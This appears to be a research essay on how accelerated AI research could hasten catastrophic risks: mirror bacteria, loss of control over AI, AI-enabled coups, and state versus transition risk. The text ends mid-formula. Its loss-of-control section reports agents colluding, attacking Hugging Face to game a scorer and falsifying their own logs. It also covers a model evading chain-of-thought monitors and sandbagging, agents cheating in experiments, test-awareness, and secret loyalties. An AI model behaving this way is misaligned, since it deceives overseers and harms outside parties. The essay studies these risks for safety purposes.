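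Premise 3, that defences speed up less than dangers do, is more convincing here than for cyberattacks. An attacker needs one working laboratory, while a defender may have to equip millions of workers and buildings. Automated laboratories would help vaccine developers but wouldn't speed up the installation of air filters. The premise could be false for a while if defenders got the best models first. Moulange wants vaccine developers and monitoring teams to have them before the public does. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

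An intelligence explosion would make it more important to start slow projects early. Suppose a country needs five years to clean the air in its main public buildings, and a serious danger would arrive in eight years at today's pace. A programme that starts now would finish three years early. If AI brought the danger forward to year four, the same programme would finish a year late, and one that waited two years for clearer evidence would finish three years late. Governments can't make up that time with better models once the danger is close, so the slowest projects should start first, even while the evidence on uplift remains mixed.

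## Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units, and nobody knows why.

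Handedness matters because biological molecules recognise each other by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala says, "My left glove won't fit my right hand." For example, people can taste left-handed glucose, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they can't metabolise it.

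A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could live and divide like an ordinary bacterium if it had suitable food. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once, so mirror life will exist only if someone builds it.

### The warning

In December 2024, 38 researchers called on scientists not to build mirror life. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a 299-page technical report that many of them had helped to write. Their central concern is that the immune system might not stop mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Immune cells first detect the bacteria with receptors that are themselves handed, then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces, which helps to trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria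 might escape detection, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist and co-author, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibody production, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Ordinary pathogens usually need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but mirror bacteria might not, so they could infect many species of animals and plants.

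Mirror bacteria might also face few natural threats outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. They could spread like an invasive species and keep exposing people, animals and crops to infection.

Adamala and colleagues state without qualification that mirror bacteria would resist natural viruses, and they consider it likely that the bacteria would evade many immune defences. They "cannot rule out" the worst case, lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They don't estimate its probability, and they call their analysis necessarily uncertain.

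Several authors had reasons to hope the warning was wrong. Adamala had shared a US government grant to explore mirror-life technologies, and John Glass had spent much of two decades on synthetic cells. Ornes reports that the group asked experts to try to disprove the danger, and that most who looked became more worried. The authors are therefore unlikely to have exaggerated the danger to promote their own research, but they could still be wrong about how an organism nobody has seen would behave.

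### What other scientists dispute

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, has written the most detailed dissent. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful but thinks the evidence is too weak to justify restricting basic research. One of his objections is that the immune system might respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to mirror proteins alone, because the handedness of glycans, complex sugars on the surfaces of cells, varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA.

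This is a good objection to the claim that the body wouldn't detect an infection, but a weaker one to the rest of the warning, because immune cells that detected a mirror bacterium might still be unable to cut up its proteins. Experiments on mirror molecules could settle part of the dispute without anyone building a mirror organism.

It is harder to test how mirror bacteria would fare in nature. They would start at a disadvantage, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues think that nutrients with no handedness are plentiful enough for common bacteria to grow in many places, and that having fewer predators could make up for the remaining disadvantage. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 were less sure. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists as an open question whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all.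 One workshop participant warned about survivorship bias, since what biologists know about fitness comes mainly from organisms that survived.

Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of sources of harm to humanity. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped to start the investigation, replies that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that it could wipe out everything. Both positions go further than the evidence. Biologists have a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe but no reliable way to estimate its probability. That is enough to justify caution if caution requires little sacrifice.

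### How far away it is

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Other published estimates start at about the same point but differ about how much longer it could take:

- The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives researchers' estimate as ten to 30 years, with an investment of about half a billion dollars.
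- Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* puts most experts at one to three decades.
- *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports a range of ten to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. Jack Szostak, a chemist and co-author of the warning, says there that it is probably a long way off, but that if only a few parts are hard, "who knows?"
- Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, cite expert estimates of "within the next few decades".

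The geneticist George Church is more worried. Noema quotes him as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. But finishing would be much harder than starting, and Zhu's experience suggests how slow the work can be. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, and is still years from succeeding. A bacterium has hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, many of which biologists haven't characterised. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts.

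These estimates concern when someone *could* build mirror life. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that those who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of constructing a mirror cell. These accounts could both be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal. But the time until someone could build mirror life could shrink even if nobody is trying, because medical research makes mirror molecules easier to produce and other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells.

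### Whether AI would bring it closer

AI could probably help a lot with the design problems in building a mirror cell, such as deciding what a very simple cell needs, predicting how molecules will fold and planning how to make them. Making the molecules is slow laboratory work, though many groups or robots could do it in parallel. Getting the parts to work together as a living cell may take longest, because each attempt depends on the results of the last one.

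Few sources discuss AI's effect on mirror life in any detail. The summary of Wiblin's interview with Richard Moulange reports that Church and other leading biologists worry AI could cut the time needed to create mirror life to less than ten years. Wiblin suggests that AI would meaningfully help only a state programme, since nobody else is close enough to succeeding. The published trials of AI assistance tested much easier laboratory tasks, so they can't show how much AI would help with this one.

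An example shows how much depends on the laboratory. Suppose that laboratory work accounts for 70% of the time needed, a share chosen only for illustration, and that AI makes the remaining 30% almost instantaneous. Someone who started work today would then finish after roughly these times:

| Time needed at today's pace | Laboratory work no faster | Laboratory work 2× faster | Laboratory work 5× faster |
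|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 20 years | 14 years | 7 years | 2.8 years |
| 50 years | 35 years | 17.5 years | 7 years |

Mirror life is therefore the hardest test of the claim that an intelligence explosion would bring catastrophic risks forward together. Without AI, it may arrive decades after the others. A technology explosion that transformed laboratories could bring it into the same few years as advanced cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, a larger shift than for any other danger considered here. If AI sped up thinking but not laboratory work, mirror life would arrive somewhat sooner, but still well after the others.

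The table also leaves out a possible benefit of better AI. If models could predict how immune systems and ecosystems would respond to a mirror bacterium, those predictions might resolve the scientific dispute before anyone could build such a bacterium. But the models would need data, and one speaker at the National Academies' workshop said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

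### Why defence would probably fail

The vulnerability window for cyberattacks and pandemics closes when an adequate defence arrives, but for mirror life it might never close. People could develop mirror antibiotics, resistant crops or mirror viruses that attack mirror bacteria, perhaps faster with AI. But Adamala and colleagues think nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop bacteria that were spreading and evolving in soil, water and wild animals. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, releasing mirror viruses has "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harm.

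If this is right, premise 3, that defences speed up less than dangers, holds for mirror life even if AI makes scientists very good at designing countermeasures, because the size of the natural world limits how much of it they could protect. Medicines would still be worth having, since they might save people even if nothing could save ecosystems.

Detection of mirror organisms is at an early stage. Nield reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that British researchers have proposed, but not yet tested, a way to recognise them by treating them with fluorescent dyes and examining the twist of the light they give off. A working detector might help inspectors check a laboratory, but finding mirror bacteria in the wild could mean that prevention had already failed.

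Laboratory containment isn't reliable either. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but accidents or evolution could defeat this safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. Adamala and colleagues therefore oppose building even a supposedly safe version.

### An agreement not to build it

Prevention looks more promising for mirror life than for the other dangers. Dangerous viruses and flawed software already exist, but mirror life poses no risk if nobody builds it. Few groups could attempt to build it, and they would give up little by not trying. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells.

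Adamala and colleagues want governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to pay for it. They would also restrict the production of complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, and they suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror materials. They don't want new limits on research into mirror drugs or on most work with synthetic cells.

Support for restraint has grown quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants related to mirror life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. By spring 2026, Ornes reports, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders had said they would not fund research leading to them. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have held meetings on the subject.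 In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on the risks, noting that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create.

These steps are still mostly voluntary. A UNESCO recommendation doesn't bind governments, and a foundation controls only its own money. The National Academies' workshop wasn't meant to produce a consensus, and participants disagreed about how near the danger is and what to restrict.

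Much of the disagreement is about where to stop. Adamala sees the mirror ribosome as a natural place to stop, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop a mirror ribosome because it could speed up drug discovery, and he thinks a large gap would remain between a ribosome and a living cell. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

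Zhu proposes waiting for a later signal, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to act. Kalra and colleagues reject this kind of adaptive approach because there are few reliable early warning signs. A sharp acceleration in research would strengthen their case. Suppose going from an ordinary cell to a mirror cell would take ten years at today's pace, and new rules would take three, about as long as the latest US rules on DNA synthesis took. Governments that started work on the rules when the ordinary cell was assembled would finish seven years before the mirror cell. If research went five times faster, the mirror cell would take two years and the rules would come a year late.

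Cheap AI expertise would weaken an agreement not to build mirror bacteria, though probably not at first. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who attempts to build them to face several steps that are scientifically difficult, expensive and slow. AI would mainly reduce the scientific difficulty. The work would stay expensive and slow until automated laboratories and cheap mirror molecules became available, and a growing mirror-drug industry could supply those molecules. The exemption that makes a ban acceptable to chemists could therefore gradually make the ban easier to break, which is a good reason to monitor purchases of mirror molecules from the start.

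For now, an agreement mainly has to hold among states and well-funded laboratories. Kalra and colleagues think some of these might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment or want a weapon. They urge the United States to work with China in particular and to commit to never building mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying. Secrecy could start the race that an agreement is supposed to prevent. A mirror weapon would also threaten the country that released it, so most governments have a selfish reason to keep such an agreement.

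That reason wouldn't deter people who want to cause a catastrophe. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises a proposal for "stop and think" lines in research because they would guide only legitimate scientists. An agreement among people also wouldn't bind an AI system outside human control. Wiblin says that some researchers who focus on misaligned AI expect such a system to create even mirror bacteria easily, which would make improving biological resilience pointless. Moulange disagrees. If an AI system needs materials, laboratories and human help to make an ordinary virus, it would need much more of all three to make mirror life, so controls on them could slow the system down too.

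## Loss of control to AI systems and seizure of power by people

Faster AI research would lead sooner to AI systems that people might be unable to control. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design, train and test their successors, so people could lose control inside an AI company before it releases anything. The process therefore makes loss of control more likely as well as earlier, unless it improves methods of controlling AI just as quickly.

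### How people could lose control of the research

Part of the problem is the volume of output. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week could read about one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months, the share those people could read would fall below one millionth within four years.

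People don't have to read all the work to find common flaws. If 1% of it had a certain flaw, 500 random samples would almost certainly include an example. Rare flaws are much harder to find. If only ten pieces of work in a million had the flaw, reviewers who read one piece in 10,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of them. Yet a single hidden change to the training data might be enough to alter the next system.

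Reviewers also need to be able to recognise flaws. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to identify and fix problems. The people who supervise Claude's research at Anthropic today learned by doing such research themselves, but their successors may not have that experience. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent automated system tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds.

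A company would then have to rely on AI to check AI. In one common method, a second AI system reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that this works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

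OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be true, since a model can behave better and also be better at hiding bad behaviour. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of the improvement may reflect weaker monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

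Later models may be harder to monitor. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself, which uses a looped transformer, than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Lermen points out that automated researchers might also adopt such designs for efficiency.

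A flaw can also pass from one generation to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that a flaw could persist even without sabotage. They examine a plan in which each AI system helps to establish that its successor is safe. If an honest mistake lets a misaligned system through, that system then helps to assess the next one.

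If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to about 90%. A fast loop also gives people less time between generations to discover a mistake through ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing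 score anyway. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments for the group. This is worrying for any company that uses copies of a model to supervise other copies, because it is assuming that the copies won't cooperate against it.

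The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Still, people rely on the same records to find out what happened.

Passing a test is a far smaller aim than taking power, and activity on the board fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended. The investigation was also limited. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators agreed to say where this affected anything important. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of them, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and suggests it may be the last. The incident does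 seem to be a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it may be the last is more doubtful, because systems that hide their behaviour badly will probably keep appearing alongside any that hide it well.

OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents' behaviour has to improve too, which is a task for alignment research.

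### Whether safety research can keep up

Lermen expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research. An AI system improving at coding or mathematics can get a clear score after every attempt. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, and researchers still disagree about how to define some of these qualities.

Another problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed those internal signals, misbehaviour increased modestly. Some models may therefore be less safe than their test results suggest.

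Lermen also claims that a model can't fake high capability, but the Hugging Face agents were trying to do that. Still, a company that overestimates a system's programming ability will find out when the code doesn't work, whereas it may not discover that a system it thought was safe is misaligned until after serious harm.

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is five years away at today's pace, and the safety research needed to handle it will take three years. If capability research went ten times faster and safety research only three times faster, AI would reach that level in six months, but the safety research would take a year.

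### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Good evidence now shows that AI can greatly speed up some safety research. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether agents could fix ten known alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success).

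For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' questions in training. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

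Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods its AI agents found closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten alignment failures, these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

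The conditions favored the AI. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that AI closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The best AI method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose what to measure, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine them.

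The methods may also have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The program accepted the methods because its tests were large enough to detect a collapse in ability but too small to distinguish these more moderate drops from chance.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor that found the cheating was itself Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because this model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its reasoning. OpenAI's findings with Astra suggest that misbehavior may not stay visible in this way.

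### Checking systems more capable than the checkers

In most of these experiments, a strong model fixed much weaker ones, but a research loop needs AI systems to align successors stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried this once, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, with only about 2,400 training examples.

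That is encouraging, but the two models are close in ability. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference one eighth as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the audit score that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison, which may make its result look better than it is.

Whether such results extend to much more capable systems depends on whether anyone can still tell success from failure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Predicting how a superhuman system would behave when it could do serious harm is one of these tasks. Nobody can safely give it the opportunity and watch, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models.

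Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than those in human work. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

AI systems that do research may share blind spots if they were trained the same way. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a misaligned system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rest on a false assumption that would make them miss it, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Many favourable studies could therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem.

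One proposed solution is to train AI on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. Another is to break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues think neither is ready, because someone still has to decide whether the skill has carried over, or how to combine parts that depend on each other.

AI could also help solve these problems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving methods for evaluating AI. This is probably the best reason for optimism, because people could verify some of that work themselves. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments in which non-experts supervise work that experts can grade. If AI-assisted non-experts reliably reached the experts' conclusions, that would be evidence that weaker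 checkers can supervise stronger systems.

Premise 3, that defences speed up less than dangers, already looks doubtful for alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. It remains plausible for failures that a capable system can hide during tests, and those are the most likely to lead to a lasting loss of control.

### Seizure of power by people

Even if AI systems did exactly what they were told, the people instructing them could use them to seize power. Better alignment could make this easier, because a usurper wants obedient systems.

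Today even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. AI could remove this check, according to the report, which considers systems that surpass top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. With such systems, a very small group or even one person might be able to stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

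Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her, and an army could start using them without detecting this. A few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power gradually. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

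Davidson discussed several routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Someone could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office. The elected leader probably has the easiest start because they already command a state, whereas a private group would have to build its force without the state stopping it.

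Automated AI research makes it easier to seize power by giving a model a secret loyalty. When a large staff builds a model, someone who wants to do this has to hide it from many colleagues or recruit them. If AI did nearly all the work, few people would be able to notice. The automated researchers could also pass the loyalty on to later models, just as they could pass on an accidental flaw.

Faster recursive self-improvement could also widen the leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. An intelligence explosion might turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who feared this might strike first.

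The spread of AI capabilities would make them harder for one group to monopolize. If other developers catch up within months, a group that wants to exploit its lead has to act quickly. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the spread of hacking ability also reduces the number of people a coup needs, because a small group could disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. As long as armies consist mostly of people, anyone who wants to seize a country still needs soldiers to obey them or a way to defeat those soldiers.

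Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from multiple independent suppliers. Sharing may conflict with other precautions, since a company that restricts its best model to a few people to prevent theft or biological misuse also concentrates power in their hands. Giving a range of vetted institutions access would ease the conflict without releasing the model to the public.

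### Overlap with the other dangers

An AI system outside human control might use cyberattacks or a pathogen to weaken the people trying to stop it, as in a scenario Lermen sketches. A person trying to seize power could use the same means. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to take power could also end up letting misaligned systems take power for themselves, because they have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it.

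"Loss of control" and "seizure of power" describe who or what causes a catastrophe, while "cyberattack", "engineered pandemic" and "mirror life" describe how it happens. A single event can therefore belong to two categories, and adding the separate probabilities would count it twice. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The table gives invented probabilities of catastrophe over some period. It leaves out mirror life for simplicity and assigns each possible catastrophe one cause and one main means.

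| Cause | Cyberattack | Pathogen | Other means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| People seizing power | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Criminals, terrorists, wars or accidents | 0.5% | 2% | not counted | 2.5% |
| Total | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Taken separately, the four risks are 4% for loss of control, 3% for seizure of power, 1.5% for cyberattacks and 3.5% for pandemics. These add up to 12%, but the true total is 9.5%, because the sum counts cyberattacks and pandemics caused by uncontrolled AI or people seizing power twice, which adds 2.5 points.

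Published estimates of epidemic risk overlap to different degrees with estimates of AI takeover. Righetti's covers epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups, so adding it to a takeover estimate would involve little double counting. Moulange's covers any "AI-enabled" viral pandemic, which might include one that an AI system started by itself.

The overlap also affects how much a defence is worth. In the table, perfect protection against pathogens would remove 3.5 points of risk if an uncontrolled AI or a usurper had no substitute for a pathogen, but only the 2 points that come from other causes if they found one. Preventing loss of control would remove the full 4 points, whatever means the AI would have used. Defences against pathogens would do more to stop an uncontrolled AI if it had few alternatives, which is more likely while power stations, chip factories and armies still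 depend on human workers.

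## When a danger that arrives sooner is also larger

Faster AI research could bring all four dangers forward, though by very different amounts. Arriving sooner does not by itself make a danger larger. A danger may do less total harm if people are exposed to it for five years instead of fifty, but it may do much more if it arrives long before there is a defence against it.

### State risk and transition risk

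In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorts risks by whether they grow with time. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from entering a new condition, and people face it once. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could. Building the first AI system that can outwit its makers is closer to a transition risk, whether it happens in 2030 or 2060.

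Suppose a condition carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 50 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. If faster progress ended the condition after five years, the total would be 0.5%. A one-time risk of 4.9% from going through a transition would stay the same at any speed, unless moving faster made the transition more dangerous. It might well do so if people had one year to prepare instead of ten.

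Engineered pandemics and cyberattacks are mostly state risks. Once many people can cause them, every year brings another chance that someone will, until there is an adequate defence. If nobody could defend ecosystems against mirror life, as Adamala and colleagues expect, it would be a state risk with no clear end.

Only part of the risk of losing control of AI depends on how long development takes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly developers do it. A model already in use also has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions, so that part of the risk grows every month.

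Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure based on people's judgements, not data. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two kinds of risk contribute equally. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period, so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, half of it state risk. Going at half speed would double the state risk, raising H to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. But developers would also have more time for safety research, and in that paper a year of research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If that cut applied to the whole slower period, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 52%. Extra time therefore reduces the risk only if people learn enough in it to outweigh the longer exposure.

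### Dangers that AI would not bring forward

Faster AI progress would not make asteroids arrive sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, based on past natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species survive. If technology could remove that risk 90 years early, it would spare humanity at most a 0.01% chance of extinction. If hurrying the AI transition made it even a tenth of a percentage point riskier, the added risk would be ten times as large as the risk avoided. This supports Bostrom's judgement, as summarised in the online discussion *Superintelligence 27*, that the state risks of waiting are low compared with the step risk from AI.

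The comparison is less one-sided for catastrophes that kill millions without threatening the species. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19, about a century apart, each killed millions. If natural pandemics of this size have a 2% chance of starting each year, getting good defences a decade sooner would avoid an 18% chance of one. Diseases will keep jumping from animals to people at much the same rate whatever happens in AI, so faster progress would mostly help with this risk.

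Climate change also has its own timescale. Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the atmosphere, and oceans and ice respond over decades or centuries. But an intelligence explosion could change emissions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive industrial growth to follow rapid technological progress. That growth would bring warming forward if fossil fuels powered it, but might limit warming if it made clean energy very cheap.

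Nuclear weapons already exist, so recursive self-improvement can't bring their arrival forward. But it could raise the yearly risk of war if, as Chan and colleagues fear, rivals struck first to stop a state's lead in AI from becoming decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of such action could deter states from seeking dominance. Under their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project.

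Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see what is happening and have time to respond in a measured way. A software-driven intelligence explosion would happen inside data centres that look no different from outside, and it could leave rivals months to act instead of years. A state that isn't sure how far ahead its rival is may sabotage too early or too much, and the victim may not treat the sabotage as a limited act.

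A short crisis can carry as much risk as a long period of ordinary danger. To use invented numbers, if the chance of nuclear war were normally 0.5% a year and rose to 3% a year for three years, those three years would carry as much risk as about 18 ordinary ones. This is why nuclear war is relevant here, even though it could happen without AI.

According to an argument on the EA Forum, most of the danger probably lies in transitions, because most existential risk comes from human activity and such risks tend to be transition risks. Nuclear war is also an exception to this, since people made nuclear weapons and have lived with the resulting state risk ever since. The same could happen with engineered viruses.

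### The vulnerability window

Suppose that at today's pace a danger is 20 years away and an adequate defence is 22 years away, so the vulnerability window between them lasts two years. If everything goes ten times faster, the danger arrives after two years and the defence after 2.2. The window shrinks to about ten weeks.

Now suppose that five of the 22 years of work on the defence cannot go faster. The other 17 years shrink to 1.7, and the defence arrives after 6.7 years. The danger still arrives after two, so the window lasts 4.7 years, more than twice as long as it would without acceleration.

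In general, if the danger takes T years at today's pace, the defence takes D years, f of those years cannot be compressed, and everything else goes s times faster, then

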